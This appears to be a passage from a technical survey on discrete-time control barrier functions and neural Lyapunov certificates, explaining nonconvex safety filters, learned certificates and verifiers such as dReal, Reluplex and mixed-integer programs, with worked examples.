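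One way to build h is from an emergency manoeuvre, as *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) does. Let h(x) be the smallest safety margin that occurs if the machine starts the manoeuvre at x and continues it forever. After one step of the manoeuvre, the minimum covers the same future without its first moment, so h can't have decreased. The manoeuvre is therefore always a safe action. However, h may be conservative if the manoeuvre is a poor one, and evaluating h may require simulating the whole manoeuvre.

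### Why the choice of action gets harder in discrete time

In continuous time, the filter's problem is usually easy to solve. For most machines, the rate of change of the state is linear in the action, so the rate of change of h is too. The filter therefore minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. This is a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones quickly and reliably. For a single safety constraint with separate limits on each of n inputs, *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact method that passes through at most 2n breakpoints and also determines whether any safe action exists.

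In discrete time, the action u enters the safety condition through h(f(x, u)), and h is usually curved. Agrawal and Sreenath found that the filter's optimization problem therefore becomes a general nonlinear program.

Suppose a robot on a floor moves from position p to p + u, and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at the origin. Let h(p) = |p|² − 1 and γ = 0.5. At p = (2, 0), h is 3, so the next position must satisfy |p + u|² ≥ 2.5, which keeps the robot out of a disc of radius 1.58 around the origin. The robot may move to (0, 1.6) or (0, −1.6), but the average of those two actions would put it at the centre of the obstacle. The set of safe actions is therefore not convex, meaning that a straight line between two safe actions can contain unsafe ones. If the controller instead set a velocity in continuous time, the condition at the same point would only limit the robot's leftward speed,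 which is a linear constraint.

This example also allows the action (−4, 0), which takes the robot to (−2, 0), straight through the obstacle.

According to *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025), solvers for nonconvex problems run longer and give few guarantees of finding the best action. Any action that satisfies the constraint is safe, even if it is not the best, so the danger is that the solver finds none before the time step ends. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* adds that the worst-case computing time is hard to bound. A known fallback such as full braking would help, provided the barrier function guarantees that the fallback is safe.

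Sometimes the filter's problem remains manageable despite the curvature. If the robot has to stay inside a circle instead of outside one, the safe actions form a disc, which is convex, and the problem becomes a quadratically constrained quadratic program. Agrawal and Sreenath identified conditions under which this happens, and *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same change for a vehicle with limited acceleration.

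One can replace an obstacle's curved boundary with a straight one. At (2, 0) the robot could use h(p) = p₁ − 1, where p₁ is the first coordinate, to stay to the right of the obstacle. With γ = 0.5 the constraint is u₁ ≥ −0.5. This rules out the jump through the obstacle, but also the safe moves to (0, 1.6) and (0, −1.6), so the robot has to go round more slowly, with a new line at each step. *Real-Time Safe Bipedal Robot Navigation using Linear Discrete Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses linear constraints for convex obstacles. These constraints, together with turning angles computed in advance, turn a walking robot's planning problem back into a quadratic program that the robot can solve in real time.

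Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026), in *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets*, attribute the difficulty of nonconvex safe sets to conditions joined by "or". To avoid a square obstacle, for example, a robot must be to its left, to its right, above it or below it. Each of these regions is convex, but their union is not. Their method uses the current state to select a convex constraint that is enough to keep the robot in the union, and they tested it in simulation with two obstacles.

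### Checking that a safe action exists

Before anyone can rely on the filter, a verifier has to prove that the filter will always have an action to choose. For a fixed controller, the claim has the form "for all x", so one bad state refutes it, and a single evaluation of h(g(x)) confirms that a state is bad. The claim for a control barrier function has the form "for all x there exists a u". A counterexample is a state at which every action fails, so confirming one requires searching the whole set of actions. Many verifiers cannot handle this form directly because they search for a single point that violates an inequality.

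In continuous time, some methods can remove the "there exists". A linear function on a box takes its largest value at a corner, so Li and colleagues check only the corners of the set of actions, of which there are eight for three motors. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) uses variants of Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when a system of linear inequalities has a solution, to rewrite the condition without u.

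These methods depend on linearity in u, but in discrete time the best action is often not at a corner. Let x move to x + u with u between −2 and 2, and let h = 1 − x². From x = 0.5, the corner actions lead to 2.5 and −1.5, which are both unsafe, but u = −0.5 leads to 0, the safest state. A verifier that tried only the corners would wrongly reject h.

Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by verifying h together with one specific controller. This is sufficient because a controller that always satisfies the inequality shows that a safe action exists. But a poor controller can make a good h fail the check, and the check takes more computation if the controller is a network.

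### Learning a barrier function from counterexamples

Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, verify h without a controller. Their algorithm starts with a box that contains the whole safe region and finds the best action at its midpoint by global optimisation. If h is non-negative at the midpoint and even the best action fails there, the midpoint is a counterexample. Otherwise, the algorithm tests whether that action works for every state in the box, using a convex function guaranteed to lie below the true margin. If the test succeeds, or if h is negative throughout the box, the box is finished. If not, the algorithm splits the box and repeats the procedure on each part.

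The verifier needs only one good action for each small box, instead of a full controller. It stops checking a box once the box is smaller than a set tolerance, and reports the midpoint as a possible counterexample. This cutoff can make it reject a valid h, but it never accepts an invalid one.

Their systems also have bounded disturbances, which can push the next state by up to w. If L is a Lipschitz constant of h, a bound on how much h changes per unit change in the state, then such a push lowers h by at most Lw. The required inequality becomes

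h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) + Lw.

This is one constraint, where a direct treatment would need one for each possible disturbance.

Training such an h is circular because the inequality has to hold only where h ≥ 0, and that region changes as training adjusts h. Earlier methods fixed a region in advance and required the inequality at every sample in it, which can be too strict. Shakhesi and colleagues instead use the current h to choose where to enforce the inequality. They penalize samples with h above a small negative number for violating it, and samples with lower h for satisfying it. They reason that if the system can safely enter the set where h ≥ 0 from some state, that state should belong to the set. This pushes the set to grow, and another penalty applies if the set is too small.

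The function h is a quadratic polynomial because a simple h keeps the filter fast. The method uses a neural network as the controller during training, then discards it. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds it to the samples and continues training from the previous weights.

On a laptop, this took about 8 minutes for a polynomial system with two state variables and disturbances of up to 0.04. The states with h ≥ 0 form an ellipse that covers about 35% of the safe disc. Some of the remaining states may be impossible for any controller to keep safe, so the partial coverage is not necessarily a weakness of the method. The other test, balancing a pole on a moving cart without disturbances, took about 12 minutes, and the certified set covers about 63% of the permitted angles and angular velocities.

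The cart and pole have four state variables, but the problem is effectively two-dimensional. The safe set limits only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the equations for those two don't include the cart's position or speed. Because the safe set doesn't limit the cart's position, the certified filter would let the cart run off the end of its track. Shakhesi and colleagues say that the verifier's running time grows exponentially with the number of states, and they plan to work next on faster synthesis for larger systems.

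### Certifying one from samples

Another way to cover all states is to test a finite number of them and use Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the rest. Shakhesi and colleagues object that this takes many samples and makes the result conservative. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) use fewer samples by placing them densely only where they matter. They train h together with a controller and then check h for that controller, so the claim to verify again has only the form "for all x".

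Suppose each sample s passes the test with a margin δ, so that h(g(s)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(s) + δ. The aim is to prove the weaker inequality h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − γ′)h(x), with γ′ between γ and 1, for every x within a distance r of s. (Mulagaleti and Del Prete write the safe side as h ≤ 0, so the signs here are reversed.) Let L be a Lipschitz constant of h, and M one of g. Moving from s to x lowers h at the next state by at most LMr and raises h at the present state by at most Lr. The weaker inequality therefore holds at x if

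(1 − γ)h(s) + δ − LMr ≥ (1 − γ′)(h(s) + Lr),

which rearranges to

r ≤ [δ + (γ′ − γ)h(s)] / [L(M + 1 − γ′)].

The permitted distance r grows with h(s). Deep inside the set, h can decrease a lot before the state becomes unsafe, so sparse samples are enough. The samples have to be dense only near the boundary, where h is close to zero.

Their example is a nonlinear system with two state variables that must stay in a ring between an unsafe disc and an unsafe outer region. The function h is a network with two layers of 10 units. With γ = 0.2, γ′ = 0.4 and their estimates L = 1.69 and M = 1.43, r is about 0.003 at the boundary and up to about 0.06 in the deepest part of the set. A uniform check at the finest spacing would take 2,788,210 samples. Dividing the set into 32 layers by the value of h, each with its own spacing, reduced this to 273,676 samples and took 15 seconds. With γ′ = 0.8, a weaker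 requirement, 11 layers reduced the number of samples from 2,064,837 to 111,581 and took under 6 seconds. Using more layers took longer because the program generated samples over a simpler region and discarded those outside the layer.

The experiment falls short of a proof because the derivation needs an M that is certainly large enough, and Mulagaleti and Del Prete only estimated it. They took many pairs of states and recorded the largest ratio between the distance after a step and the distance before it. This estimate may be too low but never too high, since an untested pair might have a higher ratio. They mention that combining known Lipschitz constants of the controller and the dynamics would instead give a true upper bound, but probably a larger one, which would require more samples.

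The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In two dimensions, 273,676 samples works out to about 523 along each axis. The same density in four dimensions would require about 75 billion samples.

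## How does a neural network take the place of a hand-built function?

The cart's barrier function came from calculating a braking distance by hand, which was easy because the cart and its controller both had short formulas. Engineers have more general ways to build certificates, but each is hard to apply when the controller is a neural network.

### Energy, quadratics and sums of squares

The oldest choice for V is physical energy, and Li and colleagues still introduce Lyapunov functions as a kind of "energy". Take the upright pendulum under π(x) = −20θ − 5ω, at states where the torque stays below its cap. An engineer can treat the first term as a spring and the second as friction. The spring stores energy 10θ², and gravity releases 9.81(1 − cos θ) as the pendulum leans, so the total is

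V(x) = ½ω² + 10θ² − 9.81(1 − cos θ).

In continuous time this V changes at the rate −5.1ω², so it never rises, but in discrete time it sometimes does. If the pendulum is at rest at a small angle, then one step later the angle is the same but the pendulum is moving, so V is higher. The closed loop is still stable, but this V can't prove it.

A network controller adds another problem, because its output isn't divided into a spring term and a friction term. An engineer could define the torque at zero speed as the spring term, but the rest would then have to oppose the motion at every state, and reinforcement learning does not ensure that.

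The quadratic V(x) = xᵀPx requires no physics, only the matrix A of the linear approximation. But a ReLU controller with a kink at the equilibrium has no linear approximation there. The sublevel sets are also always ellipses centred on the equilibrium, whatever the shape of the region of attraction. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* has an example with two state variables, a reversed Van der Pol oscillator, which must avoid a disc of radius 0.25 centred on (1, 1). The quadratic certificate is

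V(x) = 16.39x₁² + 11.40x₂² − 11.14x₁x₂.

A bound on the error of the linear approximation first proves safe convergence for V up to 1.78. A verifier then raises the threshold to 11.14, the lowest value of V on the disc, so the ellipse now touches the obstacle. Because V(x) = V(−x), this limit also excludes states on the opposite side of the origin, where there is no obstacle.

When g is a polynomial, sum-of-squares programs allow more flexible shapes for V. The linear example with V = a² + 4b² already used the idea. V changed in one step by −0.75(a − ⅔b)² − (5/3)b², which can't be positive because it is the negative of a sum of squares. A sum-of-squares program starts from a polynomial V with unknown coefficients and searches for values that make both V(x) and V(x) − V(g(x)) sums of squares, with small margins to keep them positive away from the equilibrium. For a fixed g this is a convex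 problem, which computers solve reliably if it is small.

Discrete time makes the problem larger. If V has degree 4 and g has degree 3, V(g(x)) has degree 12, whereas the continuous-time rate of change has degree 6. The program uses a square matrix with one row for each product of variables up to half the polynomial's degree. With six state variables, the matrix has 924 rows in discrete time, compared with 84 in continuous time.

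A ReLU network isn't a polynomial. The polynomial constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 describe the unit y = ReLU(z) exactly, but each unit adds a variable to the program. Sensor models and dynamics can also be non-polynomial. Yang and colleagues certify a drone that measures its height with lidar, a laser range finder. Each reading is the height divided by the cosine of an angle, cut off at 0 and 5 metres, and they note that sum-of-squares methods cannot handle such a function.

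### Building positivity into the network

If a plain network serves as V, someone has to check that it is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step. Yang and colleagues choose a form that satisfies the first two conditions whatever the weights are:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁.

Here φ is an ordinary network with one output, R is a matrix of trainable numbers, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive constant. The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

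At x = x*, both terms are zero. At any other state, the first term can't be negative, but it can be zero because φ may take the same value at many states. The second term keeps V positive there. For any vector v, vᵀRᵀRv = |Rv|², which is never negative, so

vᵀ(εI + RᵀR)v ≥ ε|v|².

The matrix therefore cannot send a nonzero v to zero, and the second term is at least ε|x − x*|. Without ε, the second term could be zero even when x ≠ x*. For example, if R has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), then RᵀR sends (1, 1) to zero. With 0.01 added to each diagonal entry, the matrix sends (1, 1) to (0.01, 0.01), and the second term is 0.02.

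The bound V(x) ≥ ε|x − x*| also means every state with V < ρ lies within ρ/ε of the equilibrium. A trajectory therefore can't escape to infinity while V falls, as it could with V = x²/(1 + x⁴). The network φ lets V take different values on opposite sides of the equilibrium, which a quadratic cannot do. If φ is a ReLU network, V consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, which are allowed in discrete time.

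Yang and colleagues also use a quadratic alternative,

V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*),

which is positive away from x* for the same reason. Training adjusts R together with the controller, so there is no need to compute P from a linear approximation. The sublevel sets are ellipses again, but V has far fewer numbers to learn. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) likewise combines a positive definite matrix with a network of smooth tanh units, in a form that is positive for any weights.

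Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, multiplies instead of adding. With the equilibrium at zero, the form is

V(x) = V₀(x) · exp(N(x) − N(0)),

where V₀ is a function already known to work near the equilibrium, such as a quadratic, and N is a tanh network. An exponential is always positive, so V is zero only where V₀ is. Liu works in continuous time and proves that V also falls near the equilibrium for every choice of weights. A similar argument works in discrete time if V₀ loses at least a fixed fraction of its value per step. One step multiplies V by

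[V₀(g(x)) / V₀(x)] · exp(N(g(x)) − N(x)).

Near the equilibrium, x and g(x) are close together, so the exponential is close to 1 and V falls nearly as fast as V₀. But in the additive form, |φ(x) − φ(x*)| can be as large as the other term however close x is to x*, so bad weights can make V rise there.

Liu also proves that networks of this form can cover arbitrarily close to all of the region of attraction. Ordinary approximation theorems are not enough to prove this, because any fixed error exceeds the required decrease in V close to the equilibrium. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

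The controller has a special form too. Yang and colleagues use

π(x) = clamp(φ_π(x) − φ_π(x*) + u*, u_lo, u_up),

where u* is the action that holds the machine at its equilibrium. For the pendulum u* is zero, and for a hovering drone it is the thrust that balances gravity. At x* the two network terms cancel and leave u*, so g(x*) = x* whatever the weights are. Suppose the pendulum's controller instead had a constant error of 0.1 newton metres. The pendulum would then come to rest about half a degree from upright. V would also rise from zero as soon as the pendulum left the upright position, so no V could satisfy the decrease condition.

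The clamp keeps the action z within the motor's limits, u_lo and u_up. It equals u_lo + ReLU(z − u_lo) − ReLU(z − u_up), so a ReLU controller with a clamp is still a ReLU network, and the proof covers the motor's limits without a separate argument.

### From an inequality to a training loss

What remains is the decrease condition. Let

F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x),

which is positive wherever V falls too little. The simplest loss is the average violation over N sampled states,

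L = (1/N) Σ ReLU(F(xᵢ)).

Suppose κ = 0.1 and V falls from 1 at a sampled state to 0.95 at the next state. V should have fallen to 0.9 or lower, so the violation is 0.05. Training can reduce the violation by raising V at the sampled state or lowering V at the next one. If training also adjusts the controller, it can change the next state.

To ignore samples outside the certified set, Yang and colleagues replace the violation at each state by

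ReLU(min(ReLU(F(x)) + c₀H(g(x)), ρ − V(x))).

H(g(x)) measures how far the next state lies outside the checked box, and c₀ is a positive weight. If V(x) is at least ρ, the second entry in the minimum is zero or negative, so the loss is zero. If V(x) is below ρ, the loss is zero only when V falls enough and the next state is in the box.

Training can reduce this loss trivially by making V so large that hardly any state has V < ρ. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues pick some states z that they want in the certified set and add the penalty ReLU(V(z)/ρ − 1) for each. A small but nonzero loss can also be misleading, because dividing V by 1,000 divides the simple loss L by 1,000 without fixing any violations.

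Even a loss of exactly zero is not a proof. A V that certifies the controller −20θ − 5ω out to 0.2 radians still has zero loss after the narrow bump is added to the controller between 0.165 and 0.175 radians, provided no sample falls in that strip. But at the unintended equilibrium x̂ inside the strip, V(g(x̂)) = V(x̂), so F(x̂) = κV(x̂), which is positive for every possible V.

With two state variables, dense sampling would soon hit a strip like this. But with six, a box of violations one twentieth as wide as the region along each axis fills only one part in 64 million of the region, so a million random samples have a 98% chance of all missing the box.

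A better optimiser doesn't remove the need to check the states between samples. Liu describes a network in which the sampled inequalities are linear in the remaining weights once the inner weights are fixed. A linear program can then satisfy all of them exactly, if a solution exists, but Liu still requires that check. Practical training loops therefore search for violations and leave the proof to a verifier.

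### Learning one particular function

Many functions can satisfy the inequalities. If V does, so does 2V, and so may functions with quite different sublevel sets. Some of these sets cover much more of the region of attraction than others. One option is to train the network towards a function whose sublevel sets fill the region, instead of accepting any valid function.

*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* builds such a target from a running cost c(x). The cost is zero at the equilibrium and at least a fixed multiple of |x|² elsewhere. It grows without limit as the state approaches the unsafe set, and is infinite inside it. The target adds up the cost along the whole trajectory from x:

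J(x) = c(x₀) + c(x₁) + c(x₂) + …, with x₀ = x.

The sum of |xₜ|², which is finite only inside the region of attraction, is the simplest case. With the new cost, J is also infinite if the trajectory ever becomes unsafe. A network can't output infinity, so the paper uses W(x) = 1 − exp(−J(x)), which runs from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at every state outside the region. Since J(x) = c(x) + J(g(x)), W satisfies

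1 − W(x) = exp(−c(x)) · (1 − W(g(x))).

This is a Zubov equation, and discrete-time versions go back to 1964. A more recent version with safety constraints contains a minimum, whose kinks can make gradient-based training harder. The 2025 equation avoids the minimum by putting the constraints into c.

A system with one state variable shows how this works. Let g(x) = x², so that trajectories converge to zero from every state between −1 and 1, and nowhere else. Choose c(x) = ln(1 + x²). For |x| < 1,

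exp(J(x)) = (1 + x²)(1 + x⁴)(1 + x⁸)… = 1/(1 − x²),

so W(x) = x² inside the region and 1 outside it. W falls from x² to x⁴ in one step. Near the edge the fall is tiny: at x = 0.999 it is about 0.002. A network that approximates W with an error of 0.001 could miss it, so a certified set usually stops short of the true edge.

The constant W = 1 also solves the equation, because it makes both sides zero, so a network trained only on the equation could learn this useless solution. The paper proves that the true W is the only bounded solution that is zero at the equilibrium and continuous there. Its loss therefore combines the squared error in the equation with the condition W(0) = 0 and a set of simulated examples. For each example, a program runs the system for a fixed number of steps and adds up the cost. It labels the starting state 1 if the trajectory diverges or becomes unsafe. The labels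 are approximate, but this does not weaken the proof, because the verifier checks inequalities on the trained network without using the labels.

For the Van der Pol oscillator, a network with two layers of 30 units certified a larger region than the ellipse that touched the obstacle. The result was the same for a model of two connected electrical machines. For that model, α,β-CROWN, a verifier built for networks, checked the certificate in 295 seconds, while dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, took 3,491 seconds. For a power system with four state variables and no obstacles, α,β-CROWN verified the network, but dReal did not finish within seven days.

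Serry and colleagues extend the method to systems with disturbances. A single starting state then leads to a set of possible states at each step, so they add up the highest cost in each set. The equation for W now has a set in place of the next state g(x), and a network can't take a set as input. In three of their four examples the set is a box, which they describe by its centre and half-widths. With two state variables, the network therefore has four inputs. A single state is a box of zero width.

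The function summed along each trajectory must shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. In one of the four examples, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks only like 1/√t, so the squared distances would add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite even though every trajectory converges. Serry and colleagues therefore use the fourth power of the distance.

Three of the examples also included networks trained on the undisturbed system for comparison. When the verifier ignored disturbances, the networks trained without them gave the largest regions. When the verifier included disturbances, those networks failed in two of the three examples, a power system with uncertain damping and a metre-long rod whose pivot could be 4 cm from its expected place. The networks trained with disturbances then gave the largest certified regions in all three, though plain ellipses also passed. Most of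 the extra computation went into the simulations. For the power system, these took 278 seconds with 1,000 random disturbance sequences per state, compared with 1.9 seconds without disturbances.

*Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains* (Serry, Sivaranjani and Liu, 2026) applies the idea before anyone has chosen a controller. The sets now contain every state that some allowed sequence of actions can reach, and J adds up the lowest cost in each set. J is finite exactly where some sequence of actions brings the system to the target. But the lowest costs at steps 5 and 6 may come from different sequences, so there may be no single action that lowers J. The paper proves that such an action exists when an extra condition holds.

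Its two examples have two and three state variables and limited inputs, and each took 5 to 15 minutes on a laptop. A grid search found actions that lower the learned W wherever W is below about 0.97, except in a central region covered by a quadratic function. Serry and colleagues regard 0.97 as evidence that their estimates nearly fill the true regions, since W reaches 1 at the edge. But how close the 0.97 level is to the edge depends on the scale of the cost. In the example g(x) = x², that level corresponds to |x| = 0.985, or to |x| = 0.54 if the cost is ten times as large. The grid search is also not a proof, and the paper leaves formal verification to future work.

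### When the controller can't see the whole state

So far π(x) has used the exact state. A real pendulum may have a sensor for the angle and none for the speed, and then the controller receives only a reading y = s(x). The usual remedy is an observer, a program that keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state. Yang and colleagues train a network φ_obs to correct that estimate:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(x̂ₜ, uₜ) + φ_obs(x̂ₜ, yₜ − s(x̂ₜ)) − φ_obs(x̂ₜ, 0).

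The first term predicts the next state from the model. The network then adds a correction based on the difference between the actual reading and the one x̂ would produce. If the estimate is exact, that difference is zero, the two network terms cancel, and the estimate stays exact.

The controller uses both the state estimate x̂ and the reading y. For linear systems, the best controller needs only the estimate, but in a nonlinear system, two different states may have the same estimate, and the reading can help distinguish them.

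A certificate that depends on x alone no longer works. Suppose the pendulum is upright and at rest, but the observer estimates its angle as 0.1 radians. A controller that applies −20x̂₁ − 5x̂₂ to the estimate then produces a torque of −2 and pushes the pendulum away from upright. V(x) rises from zero, so the decrease condition fails. V must therefore also depend on the estimation error e = x̂ − x. The new V(x, e) is zero only when the machine is at its equilibrium and the estimate is exact. It can decrease while the machine moves away from its equilibrium, if the error shrinks enough.

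This doubles the number of variables. The pendulum has four, and verification took 94 seconds, compared with 33 when the controller had the full state. Yang and colleagues also limited the torque to a third of gravity's maximum torque, enough to hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright. Earlier neural methods allowed more than eight times gravity's maximum torque, even though their controllers had the full state.

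Their harder example is the lidar drone, which flies in a vertical plane and has to stay 1 metre above the ground using measurements from six laser beams. Counting the estimation errors, the system has eight dimensions, and verification took 8.9 hours. Training the observer only through the Lyapunov loss could easily make it unstable, so they added a penalty for predicting the next state badly.

Yang and colleagues describe these as the first formally certified neural controllers of this kind to work from sensor readings. The proofs assume that the only uncertainty is in the starting conditions, so they cover a wrong first estimate but not a noisy sensor. They also require the first pair (x, e) to lie in the certified set. Since nobody can observe e directly, an engineer needs some other reason to believe the first estimate is close enough.

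## How does a program check the conditions at every state at once?

A verifier turns the condition around and searches for a state that breaks it. To check that V falls by the required fraction everywhere in a box B, it looks for an x in B with

V(g(x)) > (1 − κ)V(x).

Any state x in B that violates the condition is a counterexample, and evaluating both sides of the condition at x confirms the violation. If the verifier shows that no such x exists, the condition holds at every state in B.

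A verifier is sound if the condition holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A safety case needs soundness. Incompleteness only wastes effort, because a sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove a good certificate valid but never accepts a bad one. A program that always returned "unknown" would also be sound, so the practical measure of a sound verifier is how many queries it can settle in the time available.

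### Turning "if" into "or"

For stability, V only has to fall where it is below the threshold ρ, and the next state has to land in the box. The region where V < ρ can have almost any shape, while α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the requirement as an "or" that must hold at every x in B:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B].

Take V(x) = |x| and g(x) = x³ on the box [−2, 2], with κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. V falls by at least a tenth only where x² ≤ 0.9, or |x| up to about 0.949. At x = 2 the next state is 8, outside the box. Requiring this decrease everywhere in the box would rule out V. With the "or", V passes, because every state where the decrease fails has V ≥ 0.9.

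The verifier divides the box into pieces and settles a piece when one of two conditions holds throughout it: either the decrease condition or V ≥ 0.9. Neither holds throughout the piece from 0.85 to 0.95, because V is below 0.9 at the left end and the decrease condition fails at the right end. Cutting the piece at 0.9 settles both parts, since the left part satisfies the decrease condition and the right part has V ≥ 0.9.

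The condition "V ≥ ρ, or V falls enough and the next state is inside the box" splits into simpler conditions, all of which the verifier has to prove. For the pendulum there are five. The first is that V falls enough or V ≥ ρ. The other four, one for each wall of the box, are that the next state is on the correct side of that wall or V ≥ ρ.

### Solvers for logical formulas

One family of verifiers comes from logic. A satisfiability solver looks for values of a formula's variables that make the formula true. If the formula describes a violation of the certificate's condition, the answer "unsatisfiable" proves that the condition holds.

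Sines and exponentials are a problem for such solvers. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, note that no algorithm can settle all formulas once the sine function is allowed. They therefore allow a small numerical tolerance δ, and their kind of solver returns one of two answers. "Unsat" means that the formula is false for all values of the variables. "δ-sat" means that a slightly weakened formula, with x = 0 replaced by |x| ≤ δ, for instance, is true for some values.

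The problem becomes decidable with the tolerance and a bounded range for every variable. The proof uses a grid so fine that every function in the formula changes by less than δ/4 between a state and the nearest grid point, and it evaluates each function at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If the formula comes close to holding at some grid point, the weakened formula is true there. Otherwise, the original formula can't hold anywhere in the range, even between grid points.

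dReal, the solver that grew out of this theory, works with boxes because a full grid would be far too slow. It computes the range of each expression over a box, discards the box if the formula can't hold there, and otherwise splits it in two. An "unsat" answer is exact, but a "δ-sat" answer may be a false alarm. Gao and colleagues argue that a false alarm is still useful, since a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. This argument works well for barrier functions but fails close to an equilibrium, where a valid Lyapunov function can also produce a "δ-sat" answer.

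For ReLU networks the formula is piecewise linear, because each unit is either on or off. Fixing each unit as on or off leaves a set of linear inequalities, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can determine whether they have a solution. But n units have 2ⁿ on/off combinations, and *Reluplex* proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete.

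The following construction shows why. Take a logic puzzle with variables a, b, c and so on, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and m clauses such as "a or b or not c". The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if this clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Build a network that adds up one such expression per clause, and for each variable subtracts a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is positive on [0, 1] except at 0 and 1. No clause can contribute more than 1, so the output reaches m exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles fast, and computer scientists have no method that does.

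*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method to delay choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive, so it may not have to check every combination. Each unit has an input variable and an output variable, which may temporarily break the ReLU rule. Suppose two units compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the query is whether some x in [0, 1] gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero. The output is too small, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, and to keep the sum correct it raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit now has input 0 and output 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the algorithm raises its input to 0.5 too. This forces x = 0.5 and makes the second unit's input −0.5, whose ReLU is 0. Every constraint now holds, so the algorithm has found a solution without splitting on any unit. It splits on a unit only after repairing it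 several times (five in the paper's experiments). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the number of cases can still explode, but that the delay lets such solvers handle larger networks.

The test case was a set of 45 networks that give turning advice to unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries, each in 93 seconds or less, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three. Harder properties took much longer. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the networks in a total of about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. The number of splits was far below the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive units in a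 single network. Katz and colleagues often saw that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the variables settled the rest.

These queries concern only a single network, while a query about V(g(x)) contains the controller, the dynamics and two copies of V. Mandal and colleagues used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to handle such queries for their spacecraft. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original Reluplex method to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

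### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program maximises or minimises an expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. One such variable can record whether a ReLU unit is on. Suppose the unit's input z lies between l and m, where l is negative and m is positive. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encode u = ReLU(z) as

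u ≥ 0

u ≥ z

u ≤ z − l(1 − β)

u ≤ mβ, where β is 0 or 1.

If β = 1, the middle two lines force u = z, and the first line requires z to be non-negative. If β = 0, the first and last lines force u = 0, and the second line requires z to be at most zero. The encoding is exact, and a whole network can be encoded with many copies of it.

The solver first lets each β take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then confine z and u to a triangle, where u is at least 0, at least z, and at most m(z − l)/(m − l). Maximising the violation over these triangles gives an upper bound on the true maximum, so the condition holds if this bound isn't positive. Otherwise, the solver sets one β to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the calculation for each. Tight bounds l and m on z save a lot of work because they make the triangle smaller. At z = 0, where the true value of u is 0, the triangle allows u to be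 as large as 0.5 when l = −1 and m = 1, and as large as 5 when l = −10 and m = 10.

Schwan and colleagues used this without a learned certificate. They had the solver find the largest difference, over all states, between a network and a predictive controller already known to be stable. If the predictive controller can tolerate a disturbance of that size, the network is stable too.

For a Lyapunov function, the program maximises V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) over the box. The maximum can't be below zero, because the expression is zero at the equilibrium. If the maximum is zero, the decrease condition holds everywhere in the box. If it is positive, the solver has found the state that violates the condition most, which is useful for training.

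All of this requires dynamics made of linear pieces. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, studied systems that already have this form. Their verifier didn't have to list all the linear pieces of the controller. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* extended the approach to robots with curved dynamics by training another network to approximate them. The controller, certificate and dynamics model were then all networks of leaky ReLU units, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs.

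In 2021, training and verification together took at most three hours for the pendulum, covering every angle and speeds up to 5 radians per second. A drone flying in a vertical plane, with six state variables, took a day. Its controller brought it to the hovering position in 9,996 of 10,000 simulated runs, compared with 8,078 for a standard linear controller. A drone flying in three dimensions, with 12 state variables, took three days.

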